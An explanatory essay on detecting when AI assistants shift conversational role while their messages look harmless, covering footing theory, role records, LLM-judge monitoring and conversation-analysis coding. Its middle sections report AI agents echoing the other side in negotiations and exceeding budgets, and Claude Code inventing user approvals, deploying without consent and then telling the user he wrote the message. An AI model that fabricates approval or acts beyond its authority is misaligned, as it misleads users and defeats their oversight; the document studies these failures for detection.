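# Detecting shifts in an AI assistant's conversational role when the content looks acceptable

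## Conversational roles and what a content classifier leaves out

AI assistants are programs, mostly built on large language models, that answer people in ordinary language and increasingly act for them by sending messages, booking travel, and negotiating prices. Each message an assistant writes has both content and a conversational role, which is whom the assistant is speaking for, in what capacity, and with how much authority. Developers can check content with software that scores text for harm, but that software may pass a message with acceptable content even when the assistant has taken the wrong role. Finding such messages takes other methods, many of them from sociology and linguistics.

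In an invented example, a tenant asks her assistant to draft an email giving notice on her flat. The assistant writes the draft and asks whether to send it. She reads it and types "Yes, go ahead and send it." The assistant sends the email, and nothing is wrong. Now suppose that while she is still reading, the assistant writes "Yes, go ahead and send it" itself and then sends the email. The words are identical and harmless in both cases, but in the second the assistant gives up her flat without her approval. Real assistants have also written their users' messages for them.

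A role shift is a change in the assistant's role during a conversation. Many role shifts are welcome, such as when the assistant plays the interviewer because a user preparing for a job interview asked it to. A role shift is a role failure when no one with the authority to allow it has done so.

A message's role consists of whom it speaks for, in what capacity, and with what authority. An assistant can get any one of these wrong without getting the others wrong. A shop's assistant that begins to argue the customer's case against the shop is speaking for the wrong party. If it tells a customer with a rash what "I, as your doctor" would prescribe, it is claiming a capacity it does not have. A travel assistant may rightly speak for the traveller as a booking agent but exceed its authority by accepting a non-refundable fare that the traveller never approved.

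### Footing and the parts of a speaker

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) used the word "footing" for "the alignment we take up to ourselves and the others present", as shown in how people produce or receive an utterance. In one of his examples, President Nixon turned to the reporter Helen Thomas at a White House bill signing and remarked on her appearance. Goffman observed that, by the convention of the time, such remarks mainly had to be favourable, free of audible sarcasm and made by an acquaintance. Nixon's remark moved Thomas out of her professional capacity and into a domestic one, and a remark that met all those conditions could do the same.

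In another of Goffman's examples, a teacher tells a class of first-graders to listen, explains that they will all go to assembly at ten o'clock, and then tells one child to stop wiggling his or her legs. Goffman wrote that without the teacher's posture and tone of voice, it would be easy to read the three remarks as continuous text and miss the shifts between them. Chat logs lack these cues too. Goffman also thought that people change footing constantly in natural talk, so a detector that flagged every change would flag nearly every conversation.

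Goffman's most useful step for detecting role shifts was to divide the speaker into separate roles. The animator utters the words, the author chose them, and the principal is the one whose position they establish and who is committed to what they say. In casual talk one person is usually all three. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, give the example of a press secretary, who utters words that a speech writer may have composed and for which the head of state is responsible. They also describe a fourth role in Goffman's scheme, the figure, which is a character the speaker depicts. The figure matters for building a detector because an assistant that writes a story in which someone says "Yes, go ahead and send it" has not authorised anything.

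A principal always acts in a particular capacity, and Goffman noted that one person can switch capacities while remaining both the animator, who delivers the words, and the author, who chooses them. People on committees call this "changing hats". A chatbot does the same when it shifts from explaining a medicine to prescribing it. The same program chooses and delivers the words before and after the shift, so a record of who produced each line will not reveal it.

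The linguist Stephen Levinson (1988), in *Putting linguistics on a proper footing*, divided the roles more finely. He classified each party by whether it takes part in the exchange, transmits the message, has its own motive for the message, and devised the wording. A barrister is a spokesman, who transmits and words a message whose motive belongs to a client. Someone who reads out another person's statement is a relayer, who supplies neither the motive nor the wording. Dynel (2014) notes in *On the part of ratified participants* that Levinson also distinguished two kinds of legitimate listener whom the speaker does not address: the "indirect target", at whom the message is really aimed, and the mere "audience". An assistant that answers a customer in a thread the customer's manager also reads may have either kind of listener.

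### Who is the principal when an assistant writes

When an assistant drafts a letter that the user then sends, the user is principal and animator and the assistant is mostly the author. Larsen (2024), in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"), divided the roles this way and interviewed three people, for 45 to 55 minutes each, about how it felt. Each had first produced an email for a fictional situation, under instructions to leave most of the writing to ChatGPT. They called ChatGPT a tool and themselves the makers of the email when they talked about giving instructions, but when they imagined sending it, they began to say that the words were not really theirs, though they had approved them and could stand by them. Three interviews after a staged exercise cannot show how common this is, but they illustrate that people can take responsibility for wording they disown, and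 that their approval connects them to it. A letter without that approval has an author but does not properly state anyone's position, and in the invented exchange the assistant made up the approval.

When an assistant quotes a drug company's leaflet, it is the animator and the company remains the principal of the quoted words. The assistant implies only that it has quoted correctly. The problem arises when the assistant drops the attribution. If "The manufacturer says the dose is safe" becomes "the dose is safe" three messages later, the assistant is now vouching for the claim itself, though the content has hardly changed. The anthropologist William Hanks, whose objection Goodwin and Goodwin report, thought it better to explain such cases by embedding one participation framework inside another than by adding more types of speaker. A coder can apply this by asking who speaks for whom at each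 layer of quotation and keeping the list of roles short.

When the assistant negotiates for a customer, it resembles Levinson's spokesman. It chooses and sends the words, and the customer is the principal, but only within the limits of the customer's instructions. If the customer will pay at most £400 for a used bicycle, "We can do £380" commits the customer, while "We can do £450" only appears to. If the assistant writes "we can't go below £450", it has begun to speak for the seller. All three are ordinary sentences in a sale. The analysis may also extend to acts without words, such as pressing a payment button. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's proposal to apply Goffman's ideas about footing to every form of human action.

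It is harder to settle who the principal is when an assistant simply answers a question. Goffman described the principal as someone whose beliefs the words express, and whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. Without resolving this, a coder can record the position the wording expresses and who set the assistant up to speak. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) takes a similar approach to a long conversation between a journalist named Roose and Sydney, a chatbot from Microsoft's Bing team. It treats the chatbot's emoji as signs of an informal, chatty register, and holds that the inner states the chatbot described do not exist in any straightforwardly human way. It also notes how often Roose appealed to friendship to get round the chatbot's refusals. Goffman remarked that when people select the capacity in which they speak, they also partly select the capacity of the person they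 speak to. A user who writes as a friend invites the assistant to act as a friend, so the push towards a role shift can come from the user.

An assistant can also misjudge who is being addressed. *Everything Counts* (2025) analysed video recordings of people talking in French with voice agents, and found people having to manage an agent that treated any utterance, even a remark between two humans, as addressed to it or at least as requiring a response. If the tenant says "go ahead and send it" to a colleague about a different email, such an agent may take the words as its instruction. Users also help determine what role a program plays. Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, found in their video data that people sometimes treated ChatGPT as a human-like conversation partner and sometimes as a static document to consult.

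Goodwin and Goodwin argue more generally that Goffman's scheme is a set of static categories, with one model for speakers and an unrelated one for everybody else, and that it offers no way to study how the parties adjust to each other as an utterance takes shape. They cite Judith Irvine, who wanted analysts to start from larger processes, including the ties between a participant's role, their social identity and other encounters. The same criticism would apply to a system that labeled each message in isolation, since whether the assistant is entitled to answer "yes" depends on the question before it, and perhaps on an arrangement the user made last week.

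### Knowledge and the right to decide

Describing capacity and authority takes two more ideas from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. Epistemic status is what a speaker is entitled to know about a matter, relative to the other people present. Epistemic stance is how much knowledge the wording claims. If a doctor says to a patient "You've had this cough for three weeks", the sentence is a statement, but the patient will probably hear a request to confirm it, because the patient is the one who knows. Heritage (2013), in *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds*, reviews arguments that status can override wording in this way, but grants that the two generally agree and that linguistic form is a fairly reliable guide to what an utterance is doing. People also ask questions they can already answer. EMCA Wiki's *Epistemic Status*, an entry in a reference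 site for conversation analysts, points out that interviewers and courtroom lawyers usually know the answers to the questions they ask. When an assistant says "Your payment has gone through", the sentence is a report if the program has access to the bank's records and a guess worded as one if it does not. *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions* (2016) objects that Heritage explains how people recognise actions by how they recognise relative knowledge, and that it remains unclear how to establish the latter in a particular case. This is somewhat easier with software, because a log can show which records the program had opened.

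Whether a speaker may say "send it" depends on deontic authority, the right to decide what will be done, rather than on knowledge. In a 2012 passage reproduced in a University of Oxford lecture handout, Heritage argued that listeners must consult epistemic status to interpret a clause, but he made an exception for imperatives. The sociologists Melisa Stevanovic and Anssi Peräkylä developed the idea of deontic authority in *Deontic Authority in Interaction* (2012), which distinguishes announcing a decision from proposing one. Someone who announces a decision treats it as theirs to make, while someone who proposes one leaves the other person room to accept or refuse. "Shall I send it?" is a proposal, but the assistant turned it into a decision by answering its own question. It may well have known the lease's notice period better than the tenant did, but that gave it no right to end the lease.

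### What a content-based classifier takes in and puts out

A content-based classifier scores what a text says, usually for harm or policy violations, without considering the speaker's role in the conversation. In a common design, the system takes a message, sometimes with the messages before it, and splits the text into short units called tokens. A trained model then converts the tokens into a score for each category, such as violence, self-harm or fraud. The developer sets a threshold for each category, and the system blocks messages that score above it or sends them to a human reviewer. The model has learned to score text from examples that people or other models labelled as breaking the policy or not. The message "Yes, go ahead and send it" should score close to zero in every category, which is correct as a judgement of its content.

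A short argument shows why such a score cannot find the role failure. Write *x* for the text of a message and *r* for its speaker, either user or assistant. A classifier that takes in the text alone computes a score *s(x)*, in which *r* does not appear. The proper line is the pair (*x*, user) and the failure is the pair (*x*, assistant). Swap the labels and *x* stays as it was, so both lines receive the same score:

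score of (*x*, user) = *s(x)* = score of (*x*, assistant)

Whatever threshold the developer picks, the system either flags both lines, catching the failure but also raising a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the failure. Over a test set made up entirely of such pairs, the share of failures it catches equals the share of proper lines it wrongly flags, so its accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. A larger model or more training data would not help, because this result holds however good *s* is. An experimenter can also carry out the swap on a working classifier.

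The argument holds strictly only for identical texts. In ordinary traffic, wording and role are correlated to some extent. For example, "As your doctor, I" is seldom a proper opening for an assistant, and a classifier trained on examples of role failure could learn this from the words alone. At best, a text-only score estimates how often a given wording is a failure. If one in a thousand occurrences of "Yes, go ahead and send it" comes from an assistant with no permission to say it, the ideal text-only score for the phrase is 0.001 every time, including when the assistant has no permission.

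Many classifiers work from more than bare text. A developer can supply the whole transcript with a speaker label on every turn, so the input for the tenant's "yes" differs from the input for the assistant's. The label-swap argument then no longer shows that the two scores must be equal. Whether they differ in practice depends on the training. If the annotators were applying a harm policy, they will have correctly marked both lines as harmless. Training then rewards the model for giving both the same low score, even though the speaker labels would let it distinguish them. Some classifiers do apply separate rules to the user's turns and the assistant's turns, which makes them sensitive to the speaker label, but the rules still concern what each party's text may contain. Training the same model on examples marked for role failure could change its behaviour, and it would then be at least partly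 a role detector.

The speaker label identifies only the animator, the party that produced the line. A chatbot appears under "assistant" whether it is speaking as an assistant or as a physician, and so does a negotiator whether it is within its limit or £50 over. The tenant may have told the program a month ago to send routine letters without asking, or she may have told it never to send anything she hasn't read. Either instruction may be missing from today's transcript, and without it a detector cannot determine whether the assistant has permission to send.

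## Stating the intended role and listing the ways it fails

To find a role shift, a coder has to compare a message with the role the assistant's developer and user intended, which the transcript may not state. Companies that build large models publish general rules for all conversations. These rules cover who may give an assistant instructions, but not whether a particular tenant wanted a particular letter sent. A developer can fill the gap by writing a short record of the role for each product or task.

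### What the published rules settle

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec, and issued the current version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models must understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

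When these parties disagree, the "chain of command" determines whose instruction applies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level and that the model should follow the higher one. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, which mostly forbid serious harms. The other rules are defaults. For instance, if a user asks the model to "roast" them, it should generally do so despite a default against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. An assistant in an unusual role may therefore be doing what someone asked, so a coder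 has to look for the request.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, divides the parties in a similar way. The three kinds of "principal" whose instructions Claude should weigh are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude), and users. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A coder will probably find a rule easier to apply than a description of good character, so a product built on Claude may need a fuller role record.

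Goffman and Anthropic use the term "principal" differently. For Goffman, the principal is the person whom the words commit to a position, while Anthropic uses the term for anyone whose instructions count. When a travel company's assistant books a room, it follows the company's instructions, but the traveller has to pay. A role record should therefore list separately whom the assistant speaks for and who may change its role.

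As Mowshowitz quotes it, the October Model Spec allows a model to help users think through a choice, but not to treat its prediction of what they will choose as "a decision the user has already made". This applies to the tenant whose assistant typed "yes" for her. Even if the assistant predicted her answer correctly, it should have let her give it herself.

OpenAI points out that the Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes custom instructions, memory and monitoring. A coder therefore needs the product's settings as well as the published rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

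### Writing the role record

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, gave AI agents the job of booking a hotel room for a person by negotiating with another agent that worked for the hotel. The person wanted a king-sized bed and Wi-Fi for one night, with a maximum budget of $150. A role record for such an agent could look like this:

| Entry | What to write down | The hotel-booking agent |
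|---|---|---|
| Speaks for | Whose position its messages commit | The guest, and never the hotel |
| Capacity | The standing in which it speaks | Booking agent, not hotel staff |
| Permitted decisions | What it may settle alone and what it must ask about | May accept a king room with Wi-Fi at up to $150; must ask the guest before paying more |
| Who may change this | Who can alter the entries above, and how | The guest or the developer, by explicit instruction; never the hotel |

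The researchers' own instructions were less definite about the price. They set the $150 maximum but did not forbid the agent to exceed it. Their scoring scheme gave the agent a point for every dollar below the maximum and took one away for every dollar above it. In one conversation the hotel offered late checkout for another $20, which brought the price to $160, and the customer's agent moved to close the deal. The higher price lowered the agent's score by 20 points and late checkout added only 3, so the addition was a bad bargain. It is impossible to tell whether the agent also exceeded its authority, because the instructions do not make clear whether the budget was a limit or a preference.

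To use the record, a coder fills in the first three entries again from the message. If the new entries differ from the old ones, the role has shifted. The coder then checks whether someone named in the last entry had already permitted the shift. A shift without such permission is a role failure. If the permission could be somewhere the coder can't access, the coder labels the shift "undetermined".

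It also helps to note the source and date of each permission. The October Model Spec has a new section on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, so a permission may come from well outside the current conversation. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating. In the hotel case, an agent that may not pay more than $150 also may not ask another program to pay more.

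### Shifts that someone has allowed

When a user asks an assistant to role-play, its role changes only for that exercise. For example, it may play an interviewer until the practice interview ends. The request should be explicit. Newsroom America reports that under the new Spec, a user or developer may request a one-sided answer, but the model should not give one based only on a guess that they would like it.

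A business can assign its assistant an operator persona through instructions that the user may never see. A hotel chain, for example, might instruct its assistant to call itself Marco and talk like a concierge. A coder who reads only the visible conversation could mistake this persona for a role failure, so coders also need the operator's instructions. The persona does not give the assistant more authority. It may recommend a restaurant, but it may not charge a deposit to the guest's card unless both the hotel and the guest have allowed it.

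When an assistant ghostwrites, "I" refers to the user. The user has allowed the assistant to choose words for them, but not to reveal everything it knows about them. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and ChatGPT should leave it out. A draft that announced the pregnancy would be polite, true and in the right voice, but it would disclose something the user had not decided to share.

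Quotation and translation also put another person's "I" into the assistant's output. If a tenant asks for a Spanish version of "I won't pay for the repair", the "I" still refers to the tenant, although the assistant chose the Spanish words. The assistant would overstep if it added "but I could pay half", because the tenant never made that offer. A detector that looks only for a change of voice can wrongly flag any of these permitted shifts.

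### Role failures under the three questions

The following invented lines would all be failures under the hotel-booking record, assuming that the guest had given no further permission.

| Question | Failure | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | Speaks for the other side | To the hotel: "We look forward to having you with us on the 25th." |
| For whom? | Speaks as its own user | After asking the guest whether to book: "Yes, that one's fine, thanks." |
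| For whom? | Treats the other side as its client | To the hotel: "I've found you a lovely room. Can I help with anything else?" |
| In what capacity? | Claims a standing it lacks | To the guest: "As a solicitor, I can tell you this deposit clause is void." |
| In what capacity? | Stays in a role after it has ended | To the guest, once a practice complaint is over: "I've told my front desk to refund you." |
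| With what authority? | Exceeds its limit | To the hotel: "We'll take it at $165." |
| With what authority? | Makes the other side's decision | To the hotel: "I'll include breakfast at no charge." |
| With what authority? | Reports approval it does not have | To the hotel: "She's happy with the non-refundable rate." |
| With what authority? | Discloses without permission | To the hotel: "She's pregnant, so a lower floor would be best." |

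One line can fail in more than one way. An agent that offers the hotel a free breakfast is talking like the hotel and making a decision that belongs to the hotel, so a coder should mark both failures. If the agent answers its own question as the guest and then books the room, the answer is a failure in whom the agent speaks for, and the booking is a failure of authority.

The three questions also call for different evidence. A reader who knows which side the agent is on can often tell from the wording that "We look forward to having you with us" is wrong. In "We'll take it at $165", only the number is wrong, and the reader must know the guest's limit to notice. To judge a claim of professional standing, the reader needs to know what the program is and what its operator has set it up to do.

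### Drift of tone

A change of tone is not a role shift if every entry in the record stays the same. An assistant may begin with "Good afternoon, I am enquiring about a room" and end with "Brilliant, thanks so much!" while still bargaining for the guest within the guest's budget. In a real example from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a customer's agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was chatty and informal but negotiated as a buyer throughout. It told the hotel that the city view sounded nice but the price was "pushing my budget".

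OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rules. Context alone may change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction should change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI did not write this rule about conversational roles, but it applies well to them. A user who starts joking invites jokes in return, but has not asked the booking agent to act as a friend who decides things for them. The October update also retired most of OpenAI's detailed style guidance and left the model to adapt its style to people's preferences, so a detector that treats style changes as role shifts would probably raise more false alarms.

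Tone can still be a clue. If a booking assistant begins to write "I'm always here for you", it may be shifting into a companion's role. The coder should then check how it acts in that role, for example whether it discourages the user from asking anyone else.

### Agents that talk like the other side

An agent is echoing when it abandons its assigned role and talks like its conversational partner. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce looked for echoing in more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents. In most of them, a customer's agent dealt with a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring scheme, and the two exchanged only messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with 3 of the seller's and ran each of the 66 configurations at least ten times. They also paired doctor and patient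 agents in a medical consultation.

Some of the failures are obvious. After a hotel's agent confirmed a reservation, the customer's agent sent the confirmation back and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In a supply deal, the seller's agent could not find the battery cells in its catalogue, so the buyer's agent wrote a sales proposal for 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. In a car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $36,000 with a backup camera. The buyer's agent replied that it could "include the backup camera" and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted. The buyer saved $1,000, so a coder cannot rule out a role failure just because the result was good.

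Another line is harder to classify. One customer's agent wrote to the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you", and then asked whether it could help with anything else. The researchers read this as the language of hotel staff. But the agent worked for a guest and had a tool for saving offers, so it could properly have written the same words to that guest. It may have mistaken the hotel for its client. Another customer's agent, in its reasoning before replying to a hotel, called the reader of its reply "the user". Mistaking the hotel for the client is also a failure over whom the agent works for, but a developer might fix it by labelling the other agent's messages more clearly.

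#### How often agents echoed

Echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent depending on the model. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations across the three kinds of deal, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2 to 10 per cent. Rates also varied by task, with GPT-4o echoing in 58 per cent of car sales, 25 per cent of hotel bookings and 17 per cent of supply deals. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that did not (32.8 per cent against 37.7), and more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

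The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. Newer models in the study were not reliably better. GPT-5 had the lowest rates, but Meta's older Llama 3.1 models, at 9.1 and 11.5 per cent, had much lower rates than the Gemini models.

Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents did. The researchers suggest that companies mostly train models to serve customers, so a model playing a customer reverts to serving. Researchers had seen such role swaps before, including in programs that simulate users during tests. The printed instructions for judging hotel conversations may have contributed to the difference, because they list the warning signs of a customer's agent talking like a hotel but mention the reverse only briefly, in a closing rule.

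Echoing was rarer in the medical consultations, appearing in 2 per cent of GPT-5's conversations and 15 to 18 per cent of those with Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers suspect that a doctor's clear authority helps to keep the roles apart. However, the smaller Llama model echoed in 30 per cent of consultations, well above its rate in the deals. The researchers warn that advisory conversations are harder to judge, since a patient who discusses test results with a doctor may just be cooperating.

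Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8, so a monitor that read only the first seven turns would miss at least half the cases. The researchers think models may lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows. Another possible reason is that closing a sale involves a lot of service language. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so it typically began near the end, when the parties are confirming details and thanking each other. Several of the printed examples come from that stage. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run long negotiations that close late and short ones that close early.

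The researchers checked for echoing only in the 93.2 per cent of runs that ended in a completed deal. Every echoing conversation in the main results had therefore passed the usual test of success, so a developer who tracks completed bookings could miss the problem entirely. Without the failed runs for comparison, these results do not show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely to fail.

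#### What reduced it

Stricter instructions helped a little. The researchers tried three descriptions of the customer's role, and the strictest told the agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Gemini-2.5-Flash still echoed at about the same rate, and the researchers concluded that the cause lies deeper than the prompt. Their hotel prompt leaves some doubt about this, because all three versions told the customer's agent that it had "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which the hotel normally decides. The strictest version also began by telling the agent to book a room "for yourself", although a later line said it was booking for a human. A developer who tried to fill in a role record from this prompt would have encountered both problems.

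Making agents state their role worked better. The researchers required every reply to contain a short description of the agent's role and the message itself, and passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9 per cent in the GPT and Sonnet models. The researchers did not test the Gemini models this way because of technical problems with structured replies, so this figure cannot be compared with the 70 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

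An attempt to remind agents of their role failed. Every few turns, the software added an agent's identity instruction to one of that agent's earlier messages. One customer's agent kept writing as if it were the hotel, and below that text it repeated the reminder that it was a customer agent. A detector should therefore compare an agent's stated role with the rest of what it writes, and not accept the statement as proof.

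#### How the researchers identified echoing

The researchers used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label conversations. They gave it each whole conversation with a description of both roles, and had it label whether either agent had left its role, which agent did, and the first message where this happened. When people labelled a sample of 150 conversations without seeing the judge's answers, they agreed with it 91.1 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82.

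The reviewers were AI researchers who worked from the same instructions as the judge. Their agreement shows that people and the model applied the criteria in much the same way, but not whether the criteria were right. The published percentages also fit a sample of 90 better than one of 150. In car sales, for example, the reviewers agreed with the judge on 90 per cent of conversations, confirmed 80 per cent of its flags and found no cases it had missed. A sample of 30 conversations with three false alarms would give those figures, and the percentages for the other two kinds of deal also fit samples of 30.

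The judge caught 95 per cent of the cases that the reviewers found, but this figure depends on the sample, in which the researchers aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations. Reviewers confirmed about 87 per cent of the flagged ones and, by the published figures, found echoing in about 4 per cent of the others. Suppose those percentages held for a model whose conversations the judge flags only 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 conversations, the judge would flag 50 and be right about 43 of them, but it would miss about 42 cases among the other 950, so it would catch only about half of all cases.

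The measured rate of echoing also depends on which model is the judge. On a sample of 100 conversations from each domain, the rate was 28.0 per cent with GPT-4o as judge and 46.2 per cent with GPT-4.1, with two other models in between. The study is therefore better evidence that echoing is common in some models than of its exact rate.

A harm classifier would presumably not flag a welcome to the Business Center Hotel, which looks harmless, but the researchers did not run a content classifier on any of these conversations. The judge could also see how every conversation ended, so the study did not test a monitor that has to decide about each message before the booking goes through.

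### Programs that write their user's messages

In 2026 several people reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had taken the user's role, much as an agent in the echoing study took the other side's. Gareth Dwyer, who used it to publish websites, asked it in January to preview an article and point out the five worst typos. It found five and then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it told him that he had written the message. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes this incident and a milder one, in which the program failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered "That's enough, thanks!" and added that it would check the missing routes manually, as if it were Dwyer.

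Dwyer had been running the program with its permission checks turned off, so nothing stopped it from acting on its own instruction. He had given it the means to publish and generally wanted it to publish things for him, but he had not decided to publish that draft. A log of the program's access rights would show nothing wrong, which is why the role record lists the decisions an agent may make as well as the tools it can use.

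In April, Dwyer (2026) collected further cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. In one, from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI processor, and then claimed that the user had given the order. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress (save its changes to the code's history) and treated its own question as the user's approval. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar behaviour with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while the program was monitoring training runs unattended. It wrote messages to itself under a label marking them as the human's, and sometimes changed how it monitored the runs as a result.

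Claude did not always insist that the user was responsible. A commenter on that post quoted a session in which Claude asked whether to commit some work, answered its own question with "Yes, please commit", and added a new instruction about which opponent to use in future experiments. When the user interrupted and objected, Claude acknowledged that the user had not written the message and reported that it had made no changes.

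These are reports from individual users, and they are not enough to estimate how often the problem occurs. Dwyer suggested that people may notice it only when the program gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, users would not report invented approvals for things they wanted anyway, though these are role failures too.

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software that assembles the conversation, sends it to the model and carries out the model's commands. He thought it was labelling some of the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. If so, the record of the conversation was wrong, and the model was reading it correctly when it replied "that was your message". He later doubted this explanation because others had seen similar behaviour with different interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website. The problem also seemed to occur when a conversation neared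 the maximum length the model could handle. In January he had hoped that Anthropic would fix the fault and publicly explain its cause, but he did not expect it to.

Commenters on LessWrong suspected that the model was at fault. A language model learns to continue any kind of text, including the user's half of a conversation. Chat software normally keeps it to its own half with markers that show who is speaking in each turn. One commenter suggested that Claude had misread or garbled those markers and continued as if it were inside the user's turn. Another thought that its training had taught it to predict users' messages. A third worried that a model could invent a user's permission to skip a test, and so no longer face a conflict between obeying the user and cheating. The commenters offered these as guesses and did not test them.

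A developer with the raw log could tell the two explanations apart. The model's words would appear as a user message if the harness was at fault, or within the assistant's turn, perhaps after a false label, if the model was at fault. A detector that relies on speaker labels could catch the model's mistake, but a harness error would make the invented instruction look like a genuine one from the user. To catch both, the detector needs a separate record of what the user typed and sent.

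## Coding roles by hand with conversation analysis

Once a developer has written a role record, someone has to read each message and decide whether it fits. Two readers may decide differently, so they need written rules and a way to measure how well they agree. Conversation analysts have written such rules for questions, requests and misunderstandings between people. Some of their codes record who is entitled to know or decide something, though the analysts did not design them for AI assistants.

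### Turns, sequences and repair

The sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis in the 1960s, at first mainly from recorded telephone calls. Okada (2024) explains in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* that analysts transcribe natural talk in detail, including pauses and stumbles, and look for patterns that people regularly use to perform a particular action. They work from what the parties do in each turn and make no assumptions about what a speaker intended. This suits the study of chatbots because a coder cannot observe a chatbot's intentions, if it has any.

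A turn is one party's contribution, and a sequence is a set of turns that belong together. The simplest sequence is the adjacency pair, in which the first turn calls for a particular kind of second turn, such as an answer to a question. The tenant's assistant opened a pair when it asked "Shall I send it?", and only the tenant could properly complete it. The assistant completed the pair itself when it typed "Yes, go ahead and send it".

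Repair is the way people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. Dingemanse, Kendrick and Enfield (2016) published a coding scheme for repair that the listener starts. Coders use it to identify the turn that caused the trouble, the turn that points it out, and the turn that offers a solution. If an assistant writes "I've told them you accept" and the user replies "You told them what?", the coder looks for the trouble in the assistant's turn. The user may have spotted a role failure or simply misread the message.

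Analysts turn such findings into a coding scheme by collecting many cases of a pattern, comparing them, and writing definitions that other people can apply. *Question sequences in interaction* (2004), a set of instructions for fieldworkers, calls for at least a hundred examples of each behaviour, and ideally several hundred, from at least three or four different interactions. By that standard, five invented approvals in one user's logs are far too few.

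### Coding questions and answers

*A coding scheme for question–response sequences in conversation* (Stivers and Enfield, 2010) sets out the rules for a project that compared ten languages. The researchers collected about 350 questions in each language from video recordings of ordinary conversation. The table lists the main decisions a coder makes and applies them to the version of the tenant's case where she answers for herself.

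| Decision | Main options | The tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a question? | By its form, or because it seeks information, confirmation or agreement | Yes, by its form |
| What type? | Yes/no, question word, or a choice of alternatives | Yes/no |
| If yes/no, what form? | Interrogative, declarative, or statement with a tag such as "right?" | Interrogative |
| What is it doing? | Requesting information, starting repair, requesting confirmation, assessing, or suggesting, offering or requesting something | Offering to send the email |
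| Who should answer? | The person the speaker looks at or names, or whose domain the matter falls in | The tenant |
| What comes back? | An answer, a response that is not an answer, or nothing | An answer |
| If an answer, what form? | "Yes" or "no", a repeat of the question's words, or both | Both: "Yes" and "send it" |

If the assistant answers instead, every entry stays the same, because the scheme assumes that a different person is responding. A coder of assistant logs therefore has to add an entry for who answered. In *An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation*, Stivers (2010) found that when a questioner in her recordings had selected someone to answer, that person gave the response 94 per cent of the time. She also cites earlier work with Jeffrey Robinson in which questioners treated an answer from anyone else as a breach of the normal order.

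The first decision, whether an utterance is a question, is hard because many questions have the form of a statement. In *The question–response system of Danish* (Heinemann, 2010), an utterance counts as a question if it has the form of one or functions as one. In Stivers's American sample, 63 per cent of yes/no questions were declaratives, such as "You don't want to do that". Of these, 87 per cent concerned the listener or something the listener would be expected to know more about. Analysts call such an utterance a B-event statement, because speaker A is stating something that listener B knows better.

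Chat logs have no intonation to help a coder tell questions from statements, but intonation is an unreliable guide even in speech. Rossano (2010), in *Questioning and responding in Italian*, found that 25 of 200 yes/no questions had the same falling pitch as ordinary statements. He could identify them as questions because they concerned matters the listener knew better and called for a yes or no. A coder can use the same cues in text. "You'd like the late checkout" is probably a question if the assistant then waits for the user to answer, but if the assistant goes straight on to book it, the assistant has made the decision for the user.

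Some coding decisions rest on convention. A fragment such as "For tomorrow?" could be short for "Is it for tomorrow?" or "It's for tomorrow?". Heinemann writes that nobody can really tell which, but under the scheme, coders classify all such fragments as declaratives because they lack the grammar of a question. Coders who follow this rule will agree with each other, but their agreement isn't evidence that the rule is right.

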